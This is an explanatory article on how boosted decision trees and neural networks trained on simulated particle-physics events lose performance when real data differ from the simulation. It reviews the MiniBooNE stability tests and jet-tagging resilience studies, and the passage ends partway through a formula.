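# Neural networks and decision trees when real data differ from the simulation they were trained on

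## Classifiers trained on simulation, and how real data can differ from it

Particle physicists often look for rare events among common ones that resemble them. They use classifiers, programs that turn the measurements of an event into a single score, high for events that look like the wanted kind and low for the rest. They usually train the classifier on simulated events, which come from a computer model of the physics and the detector, and then apply it to recorded data from the real detector. The model is good but not perfect. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a classifier was trained on and the distribution it is applied to. When errors in the simulation cause the shift, physicists call it mismodelling.

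Mismodelling can make a classifier worse at telling events apart. It can also make physicists' estimate of the classifier's performance wrong, which is sometimes more harmful. The field mostly uses two families of classifier, boosted decision trees and neural networks, and some physicists have argued that the trees lose less performance than the networks when simulation differs from real data.

### Why the labels come from a simulation

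An event is a detector's record of one collision, or of one particle arriving from space. It holds only the products, recorded as tracks, energy deposits and arrival times. Several processes can leave the same products, so nobody can tell for certain from a recorded event which process made it. *On the impact of selected modern deep-learning techniques* (2020) describes this difficulty.

Training a classifier requires examples labeled with the right answer. Simulated events have these labels because physicists know how they generated them, as *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021) explains. For example, a physicist who wants a million Higgs boson decays sets the program to generate them. The program first simulates the collision and the particles it produces, then the detector's response to those particles. Both stages involve approximations because the processes are so complex,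 according to *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics* (2019).

Simulation can also supply many more examples of a rare process than real data. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, published a set of simulated events from the Large Hadron Collider, the proton collider at CERN near Geneva. They generated about 52 million events with a Higgs boson. Two weeks of real running would yield about 1,015 Higgs events, among roughly a million events in which a Z boson produced similar particles.

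Physicists can get labels, or something like them, from recorded data. A Z boson can decay into two electrons (strictly, an electron and its antiparticle), so a pair with the right combined mass almost certainly came from a Z. Physicists apply strict identification criteria to one member of the pair and accept the other without them. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques*, used this method to collect about 10 million electrons from one year of its detector's data at the collider, with a contamination of around 0.1%, a purity possible for few other particles.

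Classifiers can also be trained on mixtures of recorded events. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) considered two recorded samples that contain the same two classes in different proportions. They proved that the best possible classifier for telling the samples apart is also the best for telling the classes apart, even if nobody knows the proportions. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the method fails if one of the classes is missing from the data, as it may be in a search for a new particle. Simulation therefore remains the normal source of training events.

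### Scores, cuts and efficiencies

To use a classifier, physicists choose a threshold on its score, called a cut, and keep the events above it. The signal efficiency is the fraction of wanted events (signal) that pass the cut. The background efficiency is the fraction of unwanted events (background) that pass it, so lower is better. Raising the cut lowers both, so one efficiency is not very informative without the other.

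Plotting signal efficiency against background efficiency for every possible cut gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, measures how well the classifier separates signal from background without depending on a particular cut. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. Metodiev and colleagues define the AUC equivalently as the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores higher than a randomly chosen background event.

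The best possible score for separating signal from background is the ratio p_S(x)/p_B(x), where p_S(x) and p_B(x) are the probability densities of the measurements x in signal and background events. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no classifier has a lower background efficiency than this ratio at the same signal efficiency. With more than a few measurements per event, nobody can write these densities down, so physicists train a model to approximate the ratio from examples. Because the examples come from the simulation, a perfectly trained model would converge on the simulation's ratio, including its errors.

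### Boosted decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one measurement. Roe, Yang and colleagues describe how to grow one in *Boosted Decision Trees as an Alternative to Artificial Neural Networks*. The algorithm starts with all the training events, tries every value of every input as a dividing line, and keeps the input and value that best separate signal from background. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and continues until the groups are pure or too small to split, or there are enough groups. The final groups are called leaves. A leaf is a signal leaf if signal makes up more than half of it, and a background leaf otherwise.

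The question that best separates signal from background is the one that reduces total impurity most. A group with total weight W and signal fraction P has impurity W × P(1 − P), which is zero for a pure group. For example, a group of 100 events, each with weight 1 and half of them signal, has impurity 25. If a question divides it into 60 events with 45 signal and 40 events with 5 signal, the two new groups have impurities of 11.25 and about 4.4, so the total falls by about 9.4.

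Single trees are unstable because a small change in the training sample can produce a very different tree. Boosting addresses this by combining many trees, often a thousand or more. After growing each tree, the algorithm increases the weight of the events that the tree misclassified and grows the next tree on the reweighted events. In the standard version, AdaBoost, a tree that misclassifies a fraction e of the total weight gets a coefficient α = ln((1 − e)/e), and the weights of the events it misclassified are multiplied by exp(α). For example, a tree that is wrong on 30% of the weight has α = 0.85, and its mistakes count 2.3 times as much in the next round. Each tree adds +α or −α to the score of a new event, depending on how it classifies the event. The combined classifier is called a boosted decision tree, or BDT. Newer packages fit each tree to the remaining error instead of reweighting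 events, but they add up the trees in much the same way. The score changes in steps because each tree only tests which side of a threshold an input falls on.

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) gives a small example with one input, three layers of 10, 20 and 50 units, and a single output unit whose function gives a value between 0 and 1. The weights and constants, about 1,300 in total, start out random. Each training step runs a batch of labelled events through the network, computes a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers, and changes every weight and constant slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. After many batches, the output serves as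 a score, and physicists cut on it as they would on the score of a BDT. The networks now in use can be much larger, but they work on the same principle. If the units use smooth functions, the score varies smoothly with the inputs.

### How recorded data differ

The CMS Collaboration uses a BDT to identify photons and electrons from the pattern of energy they leave in a layer of crystals. It trained the BDT on simulated photons. When it compared simulated and recorded electrons, the distributions of the BDT's scores visibly disagreed. The collaboration lists the causes as electronic noise, imperfect modelling of the material in front of the crystals, parts of the detector that were switched off, and radiation damage that builds up over time. Mismodelling can therefore affect a BDT, but this comparison does not show whether it affects a BDT less than a network.

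An input's values in real data may be shifted from those in the simulation. The dataset by Benato and colleagues comes with a program that imitates such shifts, and *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) gives the formulas. To imitate a miscalibrated detector, the program multiplies a particle's momentum by a constant α. With α = 1.02, a momentum of 50 units becomes 51. Physicists call a quantity like α a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what they want to measure. Many inputs are calculated from others, so one wrong constant can shift several of them at once.

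Another way to alter an input is to widen its distribution. The same program does this to each event's missing momentum, which physicists infer from what the detector did not record, by adding a random number drawn from a Gaussian. This spreads out the values without changing their average.

Correlations between inputs may differ between simulation and real data even when the distribution of each input matches. This is harder to catch because the usual check compares simulated and recorded histograms one input at a time. Modern classifiers also get much of their advantage from these correlations. *Learning to Classify from Impure Samples with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) accepts that simulations reproduce most features of the data but cautions against trusting them on all the complex correlations that such classifiers can exploit. The CMS measurements support this caution, since correcting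 the simulation cut the summed differences in correlation by factors of about 2 to 3.6, depending on the part of the detector.

Finally, the proportions of the classes may change while each class keeps its own distribution, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift. The simulated set by Benato and colleagues has about three Z events for every Higgs event, whereas real running would have about a thousand. Weighting the events can correct for this known difference, but not for uncertainty in the proportions. For one rare background, pairs of heavy bosons, *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* (2025) puts the uncertainty on the yield at 25%. A change in the proportions of signal and background does not affect the AUC or either efficiency, since each efficiency is calculated within one class, but it does change the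 fraction of selected events that are signal. If the background is a mixture, a change within the mixture also alters the background efficiency.

Simulations usually differ from real data in several ways at once. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) describes a toy experiment on air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. The experiment can include wrong physics, a wrong detector response and a changed energy spectrum, separately or together, and Kharuk treats the combination of all three as the realistic case.

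### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores follow a Gaussian with mean 1 for signal events and a Gaussian with mean −1 for background events, both with standard deviation 1, and the cut is at 1. Half the signal scores above the cut, so the signal efficiency is 50%. The cut is two standard deviations above the background mean, so the background efficiency is 2.3%.

Now suppose that both means are 0.2 higher in recorded data. The same cut then accepts 57.9% of the signal and 3.6% of the background. The classifier still ranks events equally well, and the AUC remains 0.92. Only the working point, the pair of efficiencies at the cut, has changed, and moving the cut to 1.2 restores the original efficiencies exactly.

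Suppose instead that the means stay the same and both widths grow to 1.2. The signal efficiency is still 50%, but the background efficiency rises to 4.8%. This time, moving the cut cannot restore the original performance. A cut at 1.4 brings the background efficiency back to 2.3% but lowers the signal efficiency to 36.9%. The classifier has lost discrimination, with the AUC falling to 0.88, because the distance between the means, measured in widths, has shrunk from 2 to 1.67.

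| Recorded scores | Cut | Signal efficiency | Background efficiency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as simulation | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Both means up by 0.2 | 1 | 57.9% | 3.6% | 0.92 |
| Both means up by 0.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Both widths 1.2 | 1 | 50% | 4.8% | 0.88 |
| Both widths 1.2 | 1.4 | 36.9% | 2.3% | 0.88 |

Scores can be more spread out in recorded data than in simulation even when the distribution of each input is unchanged. Suppose the classifier has two inputs, each a Gaussian of width 1, with mean 0.71 for signal and −0.71 for background. If the inputs are uncorrelated within each class, the best score is their sum divided by √2, which reproduces the scores of the example. If they have a correlation of 0.44 in recorded data, the width of the score becomes √(1 + 0.44) = 1.2. Each input's histogram still matches the simulation, but the signal and background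 scores overlap more. Retraining would not help, because the sum is still the best score available.

In other cases the classifier causes part of the loss. Suppose the two inputs are still uncorrelated, but in recorded data the second no longer separates the classes at all. The classifier still adds it with equal weight, and its AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76. A classifier that used only the first input would reach 0.84. So about half of the loss comes from the data and would affect any model, and the other half comes from relying on an input that is no longer useful. A comparison of trees with networks concerns that second half.

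Moving the cut corrects for displaced scores only if the analyst knows they are displaced. For the two weeks of collisions described by Benato and colleagues, with 1,015 Higgs events and about 1.05 million background events, the simulation predicts that about 24,400 events will pass the toy classifier's cut, about 508 of them signal. If the mean scores of signal and background are both 0.2 higher in the real data, about 38,300 pass. The surplus is 27 times the expected signal, and an analyst who trusted the simulation could mistake it for a discovery. Physicists therefore measure efficiencies in recorded data where they can, and correct the simulation by the ratio of measured to simulated efficiency, known as a scale factor. Where they cannot, mismodelling may well go unnoticed, as Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiniFool*.

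### Four views of the problem

In *Studies of Stability and Robustness for Artificial Neural Networks*, Yang, Roe and Zhu argue that decision trees degrade more gracefully than neural networks. When they distorted the inputs of simulated events from MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, their networks lost more performance than their boosted decision trees. Kharuk remarks that more powerful neural networks make more fragile predictions under a mismatch, which suggests that a model's complexity matters more than its type. Others think that networks can be built to resist shifts. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained to classify air showers without its internal features revealing whether a shower is simulated or real. Nachman considers undetected bias more important than lost performance, because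 errors in the training simulation make an analysis less sensitive, while errors in the simulation used to predict its outcome make it wrong.

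## The case for boosted trees: the MiniBooNE tests

The claim that boosted decision trees lose less performance than neural networks when data differ from the simulation comes from MiniBooNE. Between 2004 and 2006, physicists Byron Roe and Hai-Jun Yang and statistician Ji Zhu, all at the University of Michigan, compared the two kinds of classifier on the experiment's simulated events. The trees performed better on ordinary test events, and distorting the events increased their advantage.

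### The task

Neutrinos come in three types, named after the electron, the muon and the tau, and they can change from one type to another in flight. MiniBooNE produced a beam made almost entirely of muon neutrinos and looked for electron neutrinos in a detector 541 metres away. An earlier experiment, LSND, had reported a change of this kind that did not fit with there being only three types, so a confirmation would have pointed to new physics. If LSND was right, only about 0.26% of the muon neutrinos would turn into electron neutrinos.

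*The Search for νμ → νe Oscillations at MiniBooNE* (Tanaka, 2007) describes the detector as a sphere 12.2 metres across, filled with 800 tons of mineral oil, with 1,280 light sensors in its main region. An electron neutrino that hits a nucleus in the oil can produce an electron, which gives off a cone of light and leaves a fuzzy ring on the sensors. A muon neutrino can produce a muon, which leaves a sharper ring. Neutral pions are a harder background because they decay into two photons, each of which leaves a ring like an electron's. If only one of the rings shows up, the event looks like signal.

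The physicists fitted the light pattern of each event as if it came from an electron, then a muon, then a neutral pion. From these fits they calculated several hundred quantities, such as the length of the track, the fraction of the light that arrived late, and the angle between the two supposed photons. The classifiers took some of these quantities as inputs. According to Liu and Stancu's *Cascade Training Technique for Particle Identification*, the experiment needed to keep more than half of the electrons with a background contamination of about 1%.

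### Performance on unaltered events

Roe and colleagues made the first comparison in 2004, using a BDT with 1,000 trees of 45 leaves each. At equal signal efficiencies between 40% and 60%, the network let through about 1.5 times as much background as the BDT when both used 21 inputs, and about 1.8 times as much when both used 52.

The network did best with 22 inputs and the BDT with all 52. With each at its best number of inputs, the network let through about 1.5 times as much neutral-pion background as the BDT at 50% signal efficiency. The factor was only about 1.2 when a second program was used to reconstruct the events. Roe and colleagues suggested that a BDT can benefit from many weak inputs, while each extra input to a network adds weights that are difficult to optimise. The network was competitive when there were few inputs, and they wrote that there are "certainly applications where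 ANNs [artificial neural networks] prove better".

### Five ways to distort the test events

In 2006 Yang and colleagues turned to studying stability. By then the experiment had 322 candidate inputs, and they picked 30 by name, without regard to how well each one separated signal from background. This choice kept the number of inputs near the range where the networks had done best. As they point out, it also means the results do not represent the best performance MiniBooNE could reach.

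Yang and colleagues divided a pool of 50,000 signal and 100,000 background events into ten training samples, each with 5,000 signal and 10,000 background events, and trained one network and one BDT on each. For every test sample, they calculated the average and spread of the ten results from each kind of classifier. The test events were another 54,200 signal and 146,600 background events. All the events were simulated, so the study measures how the classifiers respond to artificial distortions, not to the actual errors of the simulation.

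The MiniBooNE tests trained the BDT with ε-Boost, a variant of boosting that multiplies the weight of every misclassified event by the same factor, exp(2ε), after each tree. They set ε to 0.01, which gives a factor of 1.02, so the weights change slowly.

They left the training events unchanged and distorted the test events in five ways. In the formulas below, V is an input's original value and s is the size of the distortion, set to 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% or 10%.

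| Distortion | New value | Meaning of R |
|---|---|---|
| Smearing | V × (1 + sR) | A Gaussian random number, drawn anew for every input of every event |
| Random shifts | V × (1 + sR) | Either 1 or −1, drawn anew for every input of every event |
| All up | V × (1 + s) | – |
| All down | V × (1 − s) | – |
| Mixed directions | V × (1 + sR) | Either 1 or −1, drawn once for each input and kept for all events |

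If an input has the value 50 and the distortion is 10%, a random shift might change it to 55 in one event and 45 in the next, which resembles measurement noise. Shifting all inputs up changes 50 to 55 in every event, which resembles a miscalibrated scale. The mixed distortion also resembles miscalibration, but with some inputs too high and others too low.

### What Yang and colleagues found

On the undistorted test sample, the BDT was better at every signal efficiency, and by the most at the strictest cut. The uncertainties in the table are the spread among the ten trainings.

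| Signal efficiency | Background efficiency, network | Background efficiency, BDT | Ratio of network to BDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.416 ± 0.045% | 0.238 ± 0.009% | 1.748 ± 0.201 |
| 50% | 0.885 ± 0.070% | 0.594 ± 0.027% | 1.489 ± 0.136 |
| 70% | 1.732 ± 0.094% | 1.315 ± 0.026% | 1.317 ± 0.076 |
| 90% | 4.618 ± 0.129% | 4.143 ± 0.113% | 1.115 ± 0.044 |

At 30% signal efficiency this means that about 610 of the 146,600 background events pass the network's cut and about 350 pass the BDT's.

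Smearing of up to 5% did little harm to either classifier, with typical losses of 5% to 12% for the BDT and 7% to 16% for the network. At 10% smearing, the BDT lost 19% to 57% and the network 37% to 62%, with larger losses at higher signal efficiency. The ratio of the network's background to the BDT's rose by about 15%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the BDT is more stable, at least for test samples of this kind.

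Random shifts gave results comparable to smearing. When Yang and colleagues extended the shifts to 50%, both classifiers degraded significantly once the shift exceeded 10%. They describe both classifiers as reasonably stable when all inputs were shifted up or all were shifted down. They report the shift results mainly in figures, and the text gives no numbers for shifts in mixed directions, the case closest to a detector with several miscalibrated parts.

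Yang and colleagues also compared stability across trainings, and report that background efficiency varied two to five times less among the ten BDTs than among the ten networks, with or without distortion. Their table supports this at most signal efficiencies but not at the highest. At 30% signal efficiency the network's spread is five times the BDT's (0.045 against 0.009), while at 90% it is only 1.1 times as large (0.129 against 0.113). Where this advantage holds, a physicist who trains only one model is less likely to get an unusually bad one with a BDT than with a network.

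As a cross-check, they picked another 30 of the 322 inputs and repeated the whole analysis. The BDT was again more stable. But the new inputs were weaker overall by a factor of about two, and random variation affected the results more than the distortions did, so the repeat adds only modest support.

### How large the advantage is

The 19% loss is about half the 37% loss, but this comparison covers only one end of the quoted ranges. Yang and colleagues do not list the loss at each signal efficiency. Since the losses grow with signal efficiency, the ends of the ranges presumably correspond to 30% and 90%, the lowest and highest efficiencies in their table. If a loss means a relative increase in background efficiency, the effect of 10% smearing can be calculated at both ends.

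| Signal efficiency | Classifier | Background efficiency before | Loss | Background efficiency after | Ratio of network to BDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Network | 0.416% | 37% | 0.570% | 1.75 before, 2.01 after |
| 30% | BDT | 0.238% | 19% | 0.283% | |
| 90% | Network | 4.618% | 62% | 7.48% | 1.12 before, 1.15 after |
| 90% | BDT | 4.143% | 57% | 6.50% | |

At 30% signal efficiency, the BDT's relative gain from smearing is 1.37/1.19, or 15%. This matches the 15% that Yang and colleagues quote, which supports this reading of their ranges. At 90% efficiency the gain is 1.62/1.57, or 3%. For 5% smearing, the same calculation gives only 2% to 4%. The BDT therefore already had most of its lead before smearing. At the strictest cut it was 1.75 times better than the network, and smearing multiplied this by 1.15.

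The 15% gain at 30% is probably real for these simulated events, although it is not much larger than the spread of the ratio itself, which is 1.748 ± 0.201, or about 11%. A single network and a single BDT could differ by that much by luck, but an average over ten trainings varies less. Yang and colleagues also tested the same trained classifiers on the original and the smeared events. A poorly trained network would probably do badly on both, so much of this luck cancels when the two ratios are compared. The spread of the change in the ratio, calculated separately for each training, would have shown whether the gain is real, but the published numbers do not include it.

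The comparison may also understate the BDT's advantage, because part of each quoted loss comes from the added noise and would affect any classifier. If Yang and colleagues had also trained classifiers on smeared events, comparing them with the original classifiers would have shown how much of each loss came from the mismatch. If, for illustration, 10 percentage points of each loss were unavoidable at 30% signal efficiency, the mismatch would account for 9 points of the BDT's loss and 27 points of the network's.

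The tests are also limited as a guide to real use because Yang and colleagues compared background efficiencies at equal signal efficiency. This meant choosing a new cut for every distorted sample so that the same fraction of signal passed, which a physicist cannot do with unlabelled recorded data. The choice matters most in the tests that shift all inputs up or all inputs down, where the scores of signal and background may move together and a new cut would hide the effect. A classifier could look stable in these tests and still have quite different efficiencies at a cut fixed in advance.

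### What a 10% distortion does to an input

All five distortions change an input by a percentage of its own value, so the size of the change depends on where the scale puts zero. For many quantities, zero is set by convention. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is also 293 kelvin, and a 10% error is 2 degrees in Celsius but 29 in kelvin. A classifier can learn the same things from either scale, and a tree would find exactly equivalent thresholds, but the smearing test would distort the kelvin values about fifteen times as much.

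To calculate the effect, suppose an input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and R is independent of it with mean 0 and variance 1. (Yang and colleagues say only that R is Gaussian, but these are the natural values.) The smeared value V(1 + sR) still has mean μ. The average of its square is (μ² + σ²)(1 + s²), and subtracting μ² gives the new variance:

σ² + s²(μ² + σ²)

The same "10% smearing" (s = 0.1) widens some inputs' distributions far more than others. If an input's mean lies ten standard deviations from zero, smearing multiplies its variance by 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2.01 and makes its distribution 42% wider. If the mean is zero, smearing multiplies the variance by 1.01 and makes the distribution 0.5% wider.

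The MiniBooNE inputs do differ this much. In *MiniBooNE particle identification*, Roe (2005) made public a set of simulated events with 50 inputs each. *Deep Neural Network as an alternative to Boosted Decision Trees for PID* (Stanev, Riva and Umassi, 2021; PID stands for particle identification) lists the mean and standard deviation of every input, calculated after replacing apparent error codes with the average of the remaining values. The formula then gives the following widths.

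| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | After 10% smearing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 9 | 3.451 | 0.258 | 0.432 | 67% |
| Input 21 | −0.1 | 1.875 | 1.884 | 0.5% |

Of the 50 inputs, 32 widen by less than 5%, while three widen by more than 50%. Shifts also affect the inputs unevenly. Raising all values by 10% moves the mean of input 9 by 1.3 standard deviations and the mean of input 21 by 0.005. The 30 inputs in the 2006 tests may not be among these 50, and Yang and colleagues do not give the means and widths of those 30, so readers cannot work out from the publication which ones the tests distorted badly.

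The network and the BDT were tested on the same distorted events, but they may rely on different inputs. A test that distorts a few inputs heavily and the rest very little can therefore favour either classifier. Another choice of zero would distribute the distortion differently among the inputs and might widen or narrow the gap between the classifiers. In practice, physicists would probably notice that an input was 67% wider in recorded data than in simulation, and leave it out. Liu and Stancu require that each input's distribution and its correlations with other inputs agree between data and simulation.

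Smearing also changes correlations in an artificial way. Because each input gets its own random number, smearing widens two inputs without changing their covariance, so their correlation falls. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and each has its mean ten standard deviations from zero, 10% smearing lowers the correlation to 0.8/2.01 ≈ 0.4. A classifier that depends on the correlation loses much of that information. A real error in the simulation could also weaken a correlation, but it could just as well strengthen it or shift both inputs together.

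### Changing the simulation instead

MiniBooNE's own way of representing uncertainty was more realistic. Many of the simulation's uncertainties concerned how mineral oil scatters light, absorbs it and re-emits some of it at other wavelengths. Tanaka describes how the collaboration measured these processes on small samples, then tuned the simulation's optical parameters using recorded electrons from the decay of cosmic-ray muons. They drew many random sets of parameters within the measured uncertainties and simulated the electrons with each set. They gave more weight to the sets that reproduced the recorded electrons, narrowed the range, and repeated these steps. Finally, they simulated signal and background with sets from the narrowed range. Each set changes many inputs together, as a real error in the optical model would.

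The Michigan group tested its classifiers on simulations with varied parameters. Roe and colleagues generated events with 18 parameter sets and found that the inputs and the BDT's scores remained consistent. Yang, Roe and Zhu, in *Studies of Boosted Decision Trees for MiniBooNE Particle Identification*, report that the BDT's scores were very stable on such samples even where some inputs varied a lot. They also report that the BDT did significantly better than networks in both separation and stability, but give no numbers for that comparison.

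In March 2005 the collaboration made a large revision to its optical model and then had to retune the programs that reconstruct events. Roe, Yang and Zhu, in *Boosted Decision Trees, a Powerful Event Classifier*, used this change as an unplanned test, applying classifiers trained on the old simulation to events from the new one, with the same inputs. At a fixed contamination from neutral pions, the fraction of signal kept fell by 8.3% for the BDT and by 21.4% for the network. If these are relative losses, classifiers that had each kept 50% of the signal would now keep about 46% for the BDT and 39% for the network.

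The comparison of the old and new models is the best evidence for the claim in the MiniBooNE work. Physicists had used the old model as their simulation, so the difference between it and its replacement reflects the kind of mistake they make in practice. The network lost 2.6 times as much as the BDT, a far larger difference than smearing produced at most signal efficiencies. However, this is a single change, measured against one kind of background, and the publication gives no uncertainty for either loss. The missing uncertainty matters more for the network, whose performance varied more from one training to the next.

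The choice of inputs may also have helped the BDT. The group was simulating several dozen samples, each with one parameter changed by about one standard deviation, and removing any BDT inputs that changed strongly in response. Roe, Yang and Zhu describe this work as unfinished and do not say whether it affected the classifiers in the March 2005 test. If it did, part of the BDT's resistance to such changes came from the selection of its inputs, which could also be done for a network.

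### How good the networks were

Yang and colleagues specify the boosting method for their BDTs but not their networks' layers, units or training settings. This makes the comparison hard to judge, since a poorly tuned network can be both weaker and less stable than a good one. In *Introduction to Multivariate Classification Problems*, a talk to a workshop of physicists and statisticians, Roe (2006) said he considered many of the available networks unstable because their answers often changed if one entered an input twice, multiplied an input by two, or changed the order of the inputs. Rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, as Stanev and colleagues did, removes the effect of multiplying an input by two. Roe also said that it was hard to generalise, that the best method probably depended on the problem, and that a fair comparison required tuning each method.

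Liu and Stancu's work inside MiniBooNE shows how much a network's training could matter. They gave a network and a BDT 20 inputs each, chosen to suit that classifier. At a background contamination of 1%, the network kept 39% of the signal and the BDT 54%. They then used what they call cascade training. They trained a first classifier in the ordinary way and used it to remove the easy events, which were about 90% of the background and 10% of the signal. They then trained a second classifier on the harder events that remained. With this method the network kept 60% of the signal and the BDT 63%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 3. The best result, 68%, came from using a network as the first stage and a BDT as the second.

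Neal (2006), in *Some Notes for the BIRS Workshop on Statistical Inference*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 25 and 10 units on the public MiniBooNE events. He used a Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of many networks with different plausible weights. The network misclassified 5.18% of the test events, though each training run took about a week. Stanev and colleagues later used the public events to recreate a BDT with 1,000 trees and 45 leaves per tree, following the recipe of the 2004 comparison, and it misclassified about 5.5%. Their own network, with four hidden layers, misclassified about 4.8% and trained in a few minutes, while the BDT took more than an hour. They divided the events differently from Neal, so small differences between his error rate and theirs mean little. Still, a careful network roughly matched a BDT on these events as early as 2006, and a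 modern one does slightly better.

Other comparisons from the period favoured the trees. At the same workshop, Schwienhorst summarised tests of many classifiers on several data sets, including MiniBooNE's, in which boosted trees and random forests (large collections of independently trained trees) typically did best. Those tests, like the ones by Liu and Stancu, Neal, and Stanev and colleagues, measured performance on events from the same simulation as the training events. They show that the BDT's initial lead depended heavily on which network it was compared with. They do not show whether a better network would also have lost less performance under smearing or a new optical model, and it could have lost more.

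Neal also objected to the way physicists tested for robustness. They trained a classifier on events simulated with their best guess of the parameters, then tested it on events simulated with slightly different values. He called this "a bit unfair", because the classifier had received no information about what might change. He proposed training on events simulated with many different parameter values, and perhaps giving the classifier those values as additional inputs. Physicists could then apply the classifier to recorded data under various assumptions about the parameters and see how much the result changed. The MiniBooNE tests are informative about classifiers that have not been prepared for a shift, which was the usual situation in 2006. Neal's proposal covers only uncertainties that physicists can name in advance, and he acknowledged that unknown kinds of flaws would be hard to allow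 for.

### What MiniBooNE did with its trees

*A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm² ~1 eV² Scale* (Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko and colleagues, 2007) describes two analyses of recorded data that MiniBooNE developed side by side. One used a BDT with 172 inputs. The other fitted a detailed model of the light to each event and used the fits to cut on two likelihood ratios and the mass of a supposed pion. The BDT analysis had the better ratio of signal to background, but the likelihood analysis was less affected by systematic errors from detector properties, and their overall sensitivity was similar. The collaboration presented the likelihood analysis as its main result, based on the sensitivities predicted before it looked at the signal region, and kept the BDT as a cross-check.

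*A Search for Electron Antineutrino Appearance at the Δm² ~1 eV² Scale* (2009) reports that the collaboration again used a BDT as a cross-check in a later search with antineutrinos, but only for neutrino energies above 500 MeV, where systematic uncertainties did not dominate the BDT analysis. Neither search compared a BDT with a network, so they do not contradict the Michigan group's finding that BDTs were more stable than networks in MiniBooNE. But the collaboration judged a BDT with 172 inputs to be more exposed to errors in the detector model than three cuts on fitted quantities.

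## The case that model complexity matters more than model type

Some physicists think that the more detail a model extracts from simulated training events, the more performance it loses when the simulation is wrong, whether it is a neural network or a set of decision trees. Simulations usually describe broad features of an event, such as its total energy, better than fine ones, such as the number of low-energy particles. A powerful model gets its extra performance from the fine features, which a simple model can't use. MiniBooNE's choice of a simpler analysis over its boosted trees fits this view.

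If complexity matters more than model type, a small neural network should handle the shift from simulation to real data about as well as a small set of decision trees. It would then make sense to compare networks with trees only when both use the same information.

### Swapping one simulation program for another

Most of the evidence concerns jets at the Large Hadron Collider. A jet is a narrow spray of particles that forms when a collision produces a quark or a gluon. The quark or gluon radiates more gluons, which radiate in turn (the parton shower), and the products then combine into the particles that reach the detector (hadronisation). Theory describes the energetic start of this process well, but hadronisation depends on simplified models that physicists tune to data.

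The programs Pythia and Herwig simulate the same collisions with different models of the shower and of hadronisation. To test a classifier, physicists train it on Pythia jets, then compare its AUC on Pythia jets with its AUC on Herwig jets. Herwig stands in for recorded data, but its jets, unlike real ones, have labels. Resilience is how little the AUC changes between the two.

Such a swap changes many inputs together in plausible ways, as MiniBooNE's changes to its optical model did. It may not reveal errors that the two programs share.

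The trade-off between performance and resilience is older than the use of large networks. *Looking inside jets* (2019) describes it for hand-built quantities that separate quark jets from gluon jets. It calls grooming, the removal of low-energy particles far from the jet's centre, a textbook example because grooming lowers performance and raises resilience. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) reports the same trade-off when the minimum momentum of the emissions a classifier uses is raised.

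### The frontier between AUC and resilience

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, measured the trade-off across many models on two tasks, telling quark jets from gluon jets and telling top-quark jets from ordinary ones. A fast-moving top quark decays into three quarks whose sprays merge into a single jet. For each task they used about a million jets per class from each program, without simulating a detector. They trained every network on Pythia jets, using only the momentum and direction of each particle as input, and compared networks of different sizes.

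| Model | How it works | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Expert features | A single physical quantity, such as the number of particles or the spread of energy | The definition of the quantity |
| Dense network | Ordinary layers acting on the full list of particles | 2–10 hidden layers, 1–300 units per layer |
| Particle-flow network | Processes each particle separately, then adds up the results | 1–1,024 summed quantities, 50–500 units per layer |
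| Energy-flow network | The same, but weights each particle by its energy | The same ranges |
| Particle Transformer | Compares every particle with every other | 2, 4 or 8 attention heads (parallel sets of comparisons) |

Researchers plotted each model's AUC against the percentage by which it changed between the Pythia and Herwig simulations. A model lies on the Pareto frontier if no other model has both a higher AUC and a smaller change. The Particle Transformer had the highest AUC but was among the least resilient to the change of simulation. Energy-flow networks and models using expert features were more resilient but had lower AUCs. In the top-quark task, many models had nearly the same AUC but very different resilience, so making a network larger than necessary could reduce its resilience without improving its AUC.

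Gambhir and colleagues concluded that a model's position along the frontier depends largely on its complexity. They then tried to beat the frontier with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the scores of a large "teacher" instead of the true labels. The teacher was a particle-flow network with 128 summed quantities and 250 units per layer, and the students were dense and energy-flow networks of many sizes.

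Distillation improved many students. For two dense students, the gain in AUC was larger than the loss in resilience, and both did better than a simple weighted average of the teacher and the same small network trained normally. But distillation helped less when a network was already closer to the frontier, and no student passed the frontier. Penalising large weights during training made no significant difference.

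### The quark-fraction study

A change in AUC does not show how far off a physics result would be, so Gambhir and colleagues used two particle-flow networks from the frontier to estimate the fraction of quark jets in a mixed sample. The large network was the teacher from the distillation study, and the small one had 8 summed quantities and 50 units per layer.

The method depends on the classifier's score being a probability. If a fraction κ of the jets come from quarks, the probability density of a jet with measurements x is

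κ p_q(x) + (1 − κ) p_g(x)

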